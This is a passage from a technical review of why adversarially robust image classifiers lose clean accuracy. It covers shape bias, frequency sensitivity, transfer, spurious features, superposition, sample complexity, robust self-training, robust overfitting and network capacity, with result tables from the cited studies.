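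*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) applied this test to three network designs, with the robust versions trained using an ℓ2 budget of 3. The last two columns show how often a network's prediction matched the shape, counting only images where it matched either the shape or the texture (669 to 877 of 1,200).

| Network | Clean, standard | Clean, robust | Shape, standard | Shape, robust |
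|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.52% | 39.83% | 26.39% | 65.32% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.78% | 43.57% | 25.08% | 65.56% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 57.90% | 22.20% | 70.36% |

They also removed one cue at a time. To remove shape, they cut each image into a grid of patches and shuffled them. To remove texture, they replaced it with a random artistic style, reduced the image to pure black and white, or kept only the object's silhouette. They used only images that both the standard and the robust network had labelled correctly before the change, so both started from 100%. These are the results for ResNet-50:

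| Altered images | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled patches | 58.04% | 34.46% |
| Random style | 10.68% | 15.62% |
| Black and white | 16.96% | 53.89% |
| Silhouettes | 3.95% | 22.30% |

The other two designs show the same pattern, except that the robust GoogLeNet did slightly worse than the standard one on restyled images (12.54% against 13.74%).

Itazuri and colleagues used two filters to separate strong edges from fine detail. A median filter removes noise and weak edges but keeps strong edges. After several passes of this filter, the robust networks were more accurate than the standard ones, despite their lower clean accuracy. Gaussian blur softens all edges alike, and both kinds of network lost accuracy at about the same rate as it was applied. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) also reports that robust networks rely more on shape, based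 on tests with restyled, colour-saturated and shuffled images.

This preference for shape could explain part of the lost clean accuracy. ImageNet has about 150 classes of four-legged animals, and Chen and colleagues note that texture helps tell them apart. A network that gives less weight to fur patterns will probably confuse more of these animals.

Chen and colleagues found that robust networks contain fewer neurons that detect whole objects than standard networks do. They compared each neuron's activity with images in which people had outlined about 1,400 concepts. The robust GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors than the standard one, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer detectors of object parts. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer dog detectors and 40 more sky detectors than its standard counterpart. Switching off the robust AlexNet's texture detectors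 one at a time affected decisions based on shape about as much as decisions based on texture. The network seems to recognise shapes by combining simple, general patterns.

Other kinds of training also increase reliance on shape. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that adding colour distortion, noise and blur to the training images substantially reduces the preference for texture. Training a ResNet-50 only on restyled images gave it a stronger shape preference than adversarial training did (81.37%). Training on restyled images also made networks more accurate on many kinds of distorted images. However, a preference for shape doesn't by itself protect against distortions, since Chen and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 was less accurate than the standard one across 15 common types (48.80% against 56.92%).

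### Low and high spatial frequencies

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low spatial frequencies are broad changes in brightness, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high ones are rapid changes from pixel to pixel. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) removed most frequencies from ImageNet and trained and tested networks on the rest. A network reached 50% accuracy with only high frequencies, even though the images were nearly invisible to people, and over 30% with only low frequencies, which left blobs of colour.

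Yin and colleagues tested which frequencies a trained network is sensitive to by adding one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 test images, always with an ℓ2 norm of 4, and recording the error rate. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network made far fewer at high frequencies but slightly more at the lowest ones. When they added random noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the standard network's error rate was less than half that of the adversarially trained one. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) credits a second study from 2019 with the same finding.

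According to *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023), perturbations against robust networks are mostly low-frequency, while those against standard networks do damage at both low and high frequencies. An attack uses whichever frequencies the network is sensitive to, so the common description of adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise is incomplete.

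This shift lowers accuracy on some ordinary distortions. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier result in which adversarial training reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with severely altered contrast from 85.66% to 55.29%. Contrast changes and fog mostly affect low frequencies, but frequency isn't a complete explanation. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.29% to 46.26%.

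The 50% result shows that high frequencies contain a lot of information about the label, and robust training makes networks use less of it. We can't infer from this result how much clean accuracy networks lose as a consequence, since low frequencies may supply much of the same information. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) measured how evenly a network's representations of CIFAR-10 images spread out over the available space in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. Adversarial training brought the representations of clean and attacked images closer together but made the whole set less spread out, which they interpret as a loss of feature diversity.

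### Using robust features for new tasks

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that robustly trained networks were better starting points for other tasks than standard networks, despite their less diverse features and lower clean accuracy. They took networks trained on ImageNet and adapted them to 12 other image collections, a procedure called transfer learning. The table shows results for five of the 12. In the "fixed" columns, they left the network unchanged and trained only a new linear classifier on its representations. In the "retrained" columns, they continued training all the weights.

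| New dataset | Fixed, standard | Fixed, robust | Retrained, standard | Retrained, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |

With fixed representations, the robust networks had higher average accuracy on each of the 12 collections, though some of the leads were too small to be meaningful. With full retraining, the results ranged from a 0.2-point lead for standard networks to a 3.0-point lead for robust ones. The best robust networks were also better starting points for locating and outlining objects in photographs.

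Salman and colleagues chose the best training budget for each dataset. It was 3.0 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for CIFAR-100, but about a tenth as large for most of the others. A little robustness was usually enough, and more could hurt. When they fixed the budget at 3 and varied the network design, designs with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better, as they do for standard networks. Robustness and clean accuracy therefore seem to improve transfer separately.

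The largest gains were on the two CIFAR collections, whose tiny images must be enlarged to ImageNet size. Enlarging adds no fine detail, so a network that relies on coarse patterns has an advantage. Salman and colleagues tested this idea by shrinking the images of all 12 collections to 32 by 32 pixels before enlarging them. The relation between robustness and transfer accuracy then looked much more similar across the collections. Itazuri and colleagues had also found that robust features helped most on low-resolution images. Chen and colleagues later suggested another reason, that the simple, general detectors in robust networks are easier to reuse.

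Some of the accuracy a robust network loses on ImageNet therefore came from features that are of little use on other tasks. But transfer learning fits at least a new last layer to the new task, and this layer can give no weight to features that don't help, so using the original classifier on unfamiliar images is a harder test.

### Robust features can be the wrong ones

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, study what happens when a pattern stops predicting the label. They distinguish core features, which determine the label, from spurious features, which only tend to occur with it. In a photograph of a duck, the bird is a core feature and the water behind it is spurious.

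They first analysed a linear model that predicts a number from normally distributed features. Let s² be the mean squared error on clean data and θ the list of weights. The average squared error under the worst attack is

s² + 2√(2/π) · ε · s · ‖θ‖ + ε² · ‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean length of the list of weights for an ℓ2 attacker and the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞ attacker. Lowering this error means keeping the weights small, and using spurious features can help do that.

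Suppose a spurious feature always equals the core feature in the training data. A weight of 1 on the core feature then gives the same predictions as a weight of ½ on each. The Euclidean length of the weights is 1 in the first case and 0.71 in the second, so an ℓ2 attacker can shift the second model's predictions only 71% as far. Splitting the weight doesn't help against an ℓ∞ attacker, because the weights sum to 1 either way. But if the spurious feature is always three times as large as the core one, a weight of ⅓ on the spurious feature alone gives the same predictions and reduces the ℓ∞ attacker's effect by two thirds. In both examples, the more robust model fails if the relationship between the two features breaks down.

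Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained image classifiers on five benchmarks, including birds on mismatched backgrounds and household objects seen from unusual angles. The robust networks relied on backgrounds more than standard networks did, and the effect was stronger after ℓ2 training than after ℓ∞ training, as the linear model predicts. They were also less accurate when the usual link between object and background no longer held.

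This result weakens the common argument, made by Tsipras and colleagues, that robust training should make a network's features more like those of human vision because it teaches the network to ignore changes that people ignore. A network can ignore all of those changes and still rely on something that people wouldn't. For example, a lake behind a duck is large, easy to see and hard to erase with small changes to pixels. If most photographs of ducks contain water, the lake meets the definition of a robust feature, and gradients that trace its shoreline would also look meaningful.

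Robust networks may also have readable gradients simply because they respond little to high frequencies. Such networks tend to have smooth gradients, which look more like outlines than noise does, whether or not the network uses the outlines as a person would. In their review of the field, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) treat the idea that robust representations are human-like as a hypothesis that still needed confirmation, even though much research already relied on it. Later measurements support only part of it. Robust networks use shape more and fine detail less, as people do, but they also rely more on backgrounds and cope worse with changes in contrast.

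### Superposition: more features than dimensions

A different explanation of adversarial examples concerns how networks store features. Suppose that a layer of a network outputs n numbers. Interpretability researchers often treat this output as a sum of features, each with its own direction in n-dimensional space and a strength that depends on the image. At most n directions can all be at right angles to one another. A network that stores more than n features must let some directions overlap, which is called superposition. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ is its strength, then reading off feature j gives

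aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i

The interference with feature j is the sum of the other features' activations, each multiplied by that feature's overlap with j. It is usually small on natural images because few features are active at once. Suppose 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.05. If an image activates two of them at strength 1, the interference is 0.1. An attacker who raises all 100 activations by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the interference.

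*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that small artificial networks become easier to attack as they store more features per dimension, but its conclusions about how much this matters in practice are tentative. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended this work using small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructed them. When the features were rarer, the networks stored more of them and were generally more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, interference between features was about twice as high in the standard network as in the robust one.

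Nobody can count the features in a real network directly, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's output with a few directions chosen from a large learned set. On ImageNet, the autoencoders approximated the outputs of more robust ResNet-18 networks more accurately, which suggests that these networks have less superposition. But their outputs might also be easier to approximate because they vary in fewer directions. This explanation is worth ruling out, given the loss of diversity that Huang and colleagues found.

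Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). In their artificial task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network must pass this evidence through a layer with fewer numbers than classes. The directions the network learns for the classes predict the best attack, and PGD found nearly the same attack (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions). When the layer had one number per class, none of 1,000 attacks changed the network's label without also changing the correct one.

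The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. They measured how well the overlaps between class directions in that layer predicted an attack's effect on classes other than the original and the target. With two dimensions in the layer, the correlation was 0.89, but clean accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, clean accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Overlap in this layer therefore explains little about attacks on the more accurate network, though superposition in earlier layers may still matter.

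If superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, robust training should reduce clean accuracy, because a network that must avoid interference can store fewer features. Gorton and Lewis call this tradeoff fundamental and unavoidable. But their argument applies to a network of a given size. A wider network can store the same features with less overlap, so superposition alone wouldn't create a tradeoff if any classifier were allowed. Even at a fixed size, robustness may not always reduce clean accuracy. When Huang and colleagues guided adversarial training with features from a diffusion model, both clean and robust accuracy rose while the autoencoders' error fell.

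Ilyas and colleagues attribute brittleness to patterns in the data. Stevinson and colleagues point out that, under superposition, the same feature can be robust in a network that stores it separately and brittle in one where it overlaps with others. A wider network should reduce the tradeoff if overlap is the cause, but it won't remove the tradeoff if the best clean accuracy depends on brittle patterns in the data.

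The relabelling experiments don't settle which account is right. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, from which a new network can learn. This explanation requires features to overlap in similar ways in different networks, and Stevinson and colleagues found that they can. In their artificial task, attacks transferred between separately trained networks 5% of the time when the inputs were uncorrelated and 98% when strong correlations forced the networks to arrange features the same way. Both causes may also operate together, since Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not necessary.

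## Tradeoffs caused by too little data

Robust training can lower clean accuracy even when some classifier is both accurate and robust, because the training set may be too small for the network to find it. This tradeoff would disappear with enough data, unlike the one in the Tsipras task, which remains even for someone who knows the true distribution.

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reports that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 100% of its training images, both clean and attacked, but only 87.3% of clean test images and 45.8% of attacked ones. A network of that size can therefore be accurate and robust on 50,000 photographs at once, but it generalizes less well to new ones.

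### Why robust accuracy needs more examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) analysed a task with two equally common classes. The classes are spherical Gaussians in d dimensions, centred at θ and −θ, with standard deviation σ in every feature. The learner must estimate θ from labelled examples.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, σ is 5, and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. A learner with a single example (x, y) can use y·x as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is the true value plus noise about five times as large. On clean data the noise mostly cancels over the 10,000 features, and accuracy is about 99.99%. Under attack the noise doesn't cancel, because the attacker moves each feature against the sign of its weight, whether that sign comes from signal or noise. A new example's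 score averages 10,000, and the attack lowers it by about 20,000, so robust accuracy is close to zero. With the true weights, the attack would lower the score by only 5,000 and almost never succeed. Averaging y·x over ten examples removes enough noise to bring robust accuracy above 99%.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this gap. When σ grows in proportion to the fourth root of d, one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. For a fixed budget ε, the number n needed for high robust accuracy satisfies

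c · ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′ · ε²√d

where c and c′ are constants. With fewer examples than the lower bound, the average robust accuracy of any learning algorithm, linear or not, is barely above 50%.

The proof draws θ at random, so a learner has to estimate it from the training examples. With few examples, the best guess for each entry of θ is small, so the attacker can subtract this guess from positive examples and add it to negative ones. The two classes then have the same distribution to anyone who knows only the training examples. Someone who knew θ could still tell them apart, unlike in the Tsipras task.

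The size of the gap depends on the data. In a second task, every feature is either +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy. But rounding each feature to +1 or −1 before classifying undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, and one example is then enough for both. MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, and a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robust training. The same layer made no clear difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy stopped rising well before robust accuracy did.

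Two theoretical papers seem at first to contradict the results above. Both use the VC dimension, which measures how rich a set of classifiers is by the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, the number of examples needed for the worst-case distribution grows in proportion to the VC dimension. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) proves the same for robust learning when some classifier in the set is perfectly robust. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) extends the result to tasks where none is. In the worst case, then, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning, whatever perturbations the attacker may use.

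The results are compatible because the Gaussian task is far from the worst case. Linear classifiers on 10,000 features have a VC dimension of about 10,000, so the general guarantee requires at least that many examples, whereas the Gaussian task needs one for clean accuracy and about ten for robust accuracy. An easy distribution therefore reduces the number of examples needed, but by less when the classifier must be robust. Photographs are also far easier to classify than the worst case, so the gap found by Schmidt and colleagues is the more relevant result for photographs.

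Both 2026 proofs also need a different training procedure, because picking the one classifier with the lowest robust error on the training set, an idealised form of adversarial training, can fail however many examples there are. The procedure they use fits many robust classifiers to random subsets or resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. Each classifier may be wrong at some allowed perturbation of almost every new input, but they are wrong at different perturbations, so most of them are right at any given one. Montasser shows that for some sets of classifiers, the number that must be fitted grows exponentially with the VC dimension, which would be infeasible for large networks.

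### Correct examples that raise the error

Schmidt and colleagues explain why robust accuracy is low, but not why clean accuracy falls. Their Gaussian task uses the same averaged weights for both clean and robust classification. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) uses linear regression to explain the fall in clean accuracy.

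Take two independent features with mean zero and variances of 1 and 9. The output always equals the first feature, so the true weights are (1, 0). For fitted weights (a, b), the mean squared error on clean data is

error = (a − 1)² + 9b²

The learner picks the smallest weights, by Euclidean length, that fit the training data exactly. This is a common simplified model of large networks, which can also fit their data with many different weights. With no data on these two features, the learner sets their weights to (0, 0), and the error is 1.

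Adding the point (1, 1) with its correct output, 1, makes the predictions much worse, even though the example has no noise. Any weights that sum to 1 fit it, and the smallest are (0.5, 0.5), which raises the error from 1 to 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5. The learner splits the weight evenly because it treats both weights alike, but a mistake in the second weight adds nine times as much error as an equal mistake in the first. If both variances were 1, the same point would have lowered the error from 1 to 0.5. A second correct point, such as (1, −1) with output 1, would leave (1, 0) as the only fit and reduce the error to 0.

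Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled points, which are perturbed copies of the training examples. The point (1, 1) isn't such a copy, but Raghunathan and colleagues' general theorem covers any correctly labelled additions.

Their 2019 paper has an example with real perturbations. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and the output equals the input, apart from some noise. A few rare inputs lie just to either side of a whole number and have the same output as that number, so the true function is a staircase. Ordinary training on 40 examples produces a straight line, which is almost right. Robust training has to put a flat step around every training input, and with so few examples the resulting curve is badly wrong elsewhere. With 25,000 examples, the curve is close to the true staircase and more accurate than the straight line. When the true function is flat, robust training helps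 at every sample size. Robust training on too few examples lowers accuracy when the robust function is more complicated than an ordinary one that fits nearly as well.

### Robust self-training

The regression example also suggests a remedy. The learner went wrong because it didn't know that the second feature varies more, and it can find that out from inputs without labels. Robust self-training uses them in three steps:

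1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples in the standard way.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a new classifier robustly on both sets.

In the regression example, the first fit is (0, 0), which predicts 0 for every input. Among the weights that fit the point (1, 1), the method picks those whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the first fit's. These weights minimise a² + 9b² subject to a + b = 1, which gives (0.9, 0.1). Their error is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1, compared with 1 for the first fit and 2.5 for the smallest weights that fit the point.

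Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noise-free linear regression, robust self-training produces a model whose clean error is no higher than the initial model's and whose robust error equals its clean error. The proof assumes that unlabelled data is unlimited and that no allowed perturbation changes the true function's output.

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) had already applied the method to the Gaussian task of Schmidt and colleagues. On that task, the learner needs only as many labelled examples as clean accuracy requires, and the rest can be unlabelled. Some of the labels from step 2 are wrong, but averaging over many examples still recovers the right direction.

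For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 itself came. The table gives the 2020 results of Raghunathan and colleagues with those images, under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255:

| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
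| Adversarial | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images raised both clean and robust accuracy, which can't happen by moving along a fixed frontier. They also helped standard training a little, so the fair comparison is between networks trained on the same images. With the extra images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points instead of 7.9, and TRADES lowered it by 6.7 points instead of 11.2, so both drops shrank by about 40%.

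For robust accuracy on SVHN, a shortage of images mattered more than a shortage of labels. Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from 531,000 extra SVHN images, and robust self-training with these images raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. Using the true labels raised it by at most one more point.

Raghunathan and colleagues also trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that the gap in clean accuracy shrinks as the training set grows. They infer that it should disappear with unlimited data. The trend supports the idea that too little data is one cause of the gap, but the experiments stop at 50,000 images, so we can't tell from them whether the gap would level off above zero. Later work with millions of synthetic images addresses this question more directly.

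### Are photographs far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that an accurate and robust classifier exists for common image datasets. For each image, they measured the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image with a different label. The table compares the smallest distances in each dataset with twice the usual budget ε, leaving out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images:

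| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Twice the usual budget (2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.2 |

Perturbations of size at most ε can make two images identical only if the originals are within 2ε of each other. On CIFAR-10, 2ε is less than a third of the smallest distance between two images from different classes.

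They then prove that if all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, one classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to all perturbations smaller than r. It assigns each image to the class with the nearest possible member. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A perturbation smaller than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the rest, so its label stays the same. The classifier is also locally smooth, meaning its output scores change only gradually around each image.

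Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff comes from current training methods. Standard training and some weaker defences produce networks that aren't smooth enough, while adversarial training and TRADES produce much smoother networks that generalise badly. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network labelled 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images, a gap of 16 points, compared with 6 for standard training. Under attack, the adversarially trained network's gap was 50 points.

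They tried to narrow these gaps with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. With TRADES at β = 3, dropout raised both clean and robust accuracy. The loss of clean accuracy relative to standard training shrank from 4.0 to 2.6 points on SVHN, but only from 8.3 to 7.4 on CIFAR-10. Poor generalisation therefore causes part of the loss, though dropout recovered little of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10.

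These measurements don't establish that a perfect classifier exists, because the theorem requires all possible images to be separated and a finite collection can't show that, as the Tsipras task illustrates. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution. They still expect high scores on these test sets, because nearly identical images from different classes must be rare.

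Even if a perfect classifier exists, a learner may not be able to find it. The one in the proof is built from every possible member of each class. Built from only a training set, it becomes a nearest-neighbour rule that compares raw pixels, and such rules are poor at recognising photographs. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) quantifies this problem for classes that a linear classifier can separate with room for the perturbations. If the gap between the classes isn't too small relative to the spread of the data, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy depends on the number of features, while the number needed for clean accuracy doesn't. Separation therefore removes one reason for a permanent conflict between the two, but it doesn't make the robust classifier learnable from 50,000 images.

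### Robust overfitting

Overfitting means that a model keeps improving on its training set while getting worse on new data. Large networks overfit surprisingly little in standard training, so engineers usually train them for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that doing so seriously harms adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images peaked soon after the first planned cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), which came halfway through training. It then fell steadily while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising, a pattern they called robust overfitting.

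The table compares the moment of highest robust accuracy with the end of training, for ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 (4/255 for ImageNet):

| Dataset | Robust, best | Robust, end | Clean, at best | Clean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

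Except on ImageNet, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell. Two checkpoints of the same network can therefore look like two points on a tradeoff frontier, even though the later one has just overfitted.

Stopping early also changes how methods compare. Under the attack that Zhang and colleagues had used, ordinary adversarial training stopped at its best point had 57.7% robust accuracy, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES. Rice and colleagues found that the TRADES result also depended on stopping early, since its robust accuracy fell to 49.4% when they trained it to the end. Choosing the stopping point on the test set slightly inflates the score, but choosing it on 1,000 held-out training images worked almost as well.

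Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on large weights, masking parts of images and blending pairs of images, but none was clearly better than early stopping. Only adding the 500,000 unlabelled images and stopping early gave a clear improvement, raising the best robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 53.3% to 59.8%. Larger networks also reached higher robust accuracy, although they overfitted too. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that this overfitting is much weaker at a budget of 2/255. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes it as a central failure of adversarial training that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve.

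Robust overfitting supports the view that current training sets are too small for robust accuracy at the usual budgets, but it explains little of the lost clean accuracy. At its best point in training, the CIFAR-10 network had 86.1% clean accuracy, about 9 points below standard training.

### When more data widens the gap

More data doesn't always shrink the gap in clean loss between robust and standard classifiers. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) analysed this gap for Gaussian classes, an ℓ∞ attacker and a linear loss, with a limit on the size of each weight.

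A single feature is enough to see the effect. Let its mean be 1 in one class and −1 in the other, its standard deviation 2 and the largest allowed weight 1. The learner averages the product of feature and label over its n examples. Standard training gives the feature a weight of 1 or −1, matching the sign of this average. Robust training does the same only if the average is larger than ε in size, and otherwise sets the weight to zero. For a budget of 0.5, the expected gap in clean loss is:

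| Examples | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

With one example, both learners perform close to chance. With 16, the standard learner nearly always gets the sign right, while the robust learner still often discards the feature. With 64, the average is reliably above 0.5, and the two learners nearly always agree. If the budget is larger than 1, the average eventually stays below it, so the robust learner permanently discards the feature and the gap grows towards a fixed limit.

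In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) study the clean loss of the robust classifier by itself. When the budget exceeds the feature's mean, adding examples eventually raises that loss, because the learner becomes increasingly likely to discard a useful feature. They also describe budgets just below the mean for which the loss falls, rises and falls again. The rule above doesn't reproduce this last pattern, because with any budget below 1, more examples make the correct weight more likely, so the clean loss only falls.

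These toy tasks help explain two results on real images that seem to conflict. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy on small subsets and lowered it on full datasets, whereas Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrinks as data are added. A gap that first widens and then narrows could produce both trends at different sample sizes. It couldn't produce the initial gain in accuracy, since the robust learner never beats the standard one in the task of Chen and colleagues. On MNIST, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered the clean error and that the two methods converged as data grew. They attribute the difference from the earlier result to how they initialised the network.

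When this task has many features, the gap that remains with unlimited data comes only from features whose means are no larger than the perturbation budget. If photographs contain both these features and features with larger means, more data will recover only part of the lost clean accuracy.

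## Tradeoffs caused by models that are too simple

More data can't help a network if no setting of its weights gives a classifier that is both accurate and robust. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) assumes that such classifiers exist for photographs, since people recognise objects robustly, and suggests that they are more complex than classifiers that are only accurate. Simple classifiers would then face a tradeoff that complex ones could avoid, unlike the tradeoff in the Tsipras task, which no classifier can avoid.

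### A conflict that only simple classifiers face

Nakkiran's first example has two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each of n features independently equals the label with probability 0.51 and the opposite label with probability 0.49. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. The simple classifiers in this example are the linear ones.

A linear classifier with 10,000 features can add them up and output the sign of the total. The total favours the correct label by 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so clean accuracy is 97.7%. Random noise of up to 0.5 per feature lowers this only to 97.3%. But an attacker can move every feature by 0.5 in the wrong direction, which shifts the total by 5,000 and makes the classifier wrong on almost every input.

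A linear classifier can limit this damage only by using fewer features, and that lowers its clean accuracy. With a single feature it is right 51% of the time, with or without the attack. With 101 features it has 58% clean accuracy but almost no robust accuracy, because at least 76 of the 101 features would have to match the label. For linear classifiers that give every feature a weight of 0 or 1, Nakkiran proves that

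robust accuracy ≤ (clean error)^γ

where γ is a positive constant that depends on the budget. As the clean error approaches zero, so does the robust accuracy.

A slightly more complex classifier avoids this tradeoff. It rounds each feature to +1 or −1 before adding them up, as in the second task of Schmidt and colleagues. Rounding undoes the attack, so accuracy is 97.7% on both clean and attacked inputs. Linear classifiers face the tradeoff even when the probabilities are known, so a shortage of data is not the cause.

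In Nakkiran's second example, a robust classifier has to be far more complex than an accurate one. Let z be a list of n random bits, and let g be a function that maps z to a single bit and that no program can predict better than chance without running for time exponential in n. The label is g(z), and the input is the number ε·g(z) followed by the bits of z. A classifier can get perfect clean accuracy by reading the first number. An attacker with budget ε can overwrite that number, so a robust classifier has to compute g from the remaining bits. Such a classifier is perfectly accurate, and it is also perfectly robust for budgets below one half, because rounding recovers the bits.

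Nakkiran concedes that nature is unlikely to contain functions this hard. A more realistic version would use a function that is too hard only for networks of a certain size. The first number then acts like a brittle feature in a photograph. The network can easily find the label from it, but robust training forces the network to use a harder method. These examples prove that limited complexity can cause a tradeoff. If limited complexity also causes the tradeoff for photographs, larger networks should lose less clean accuracy.

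### Small networks under adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of network size on MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3. Their smallest network had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a layer of 64 units, and they repeatedly doubled these numbers. After PGD training, the small networks gave every image the same label, even though the same designs classified images accurately after standard training. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, estimate from the published plots that robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters (adjustable weights) and reached about 95% at 3 million.

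Mądry and colleagues explain the result with a drawing of two groups of points separated by a straight line. A square around each point marks its allowed perturbations. The line cuts through some squares, so a robust boundary has to bend around them. A small network may be unable to produce that many bends.

Their CIFAR-10 results also fit this explanation. Robust training lowered the narrow network's clean accuracy by 13.3 points and the wide one's by only 7.9. On ImageNet, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that adversarially trained networks were more robust when their layers had more filters, up to twice the usual number, with some exceptions under multi-step attacks.

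A larger model helps only if training uses its extra capacity. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an artificial task with simple and complex features. The classes alternate in five bands along each simple feature and in seven along each complex one. When the simple features were enough to withstand the attack, adversarially trained networks with 2,000 units per layer ignored the complex ones. When the allowed perturbation was so large that perfect robustness required both kinds of feature, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%, the level of guessing. Such a failure can look like a lack of capacity even when the training method is the cause.

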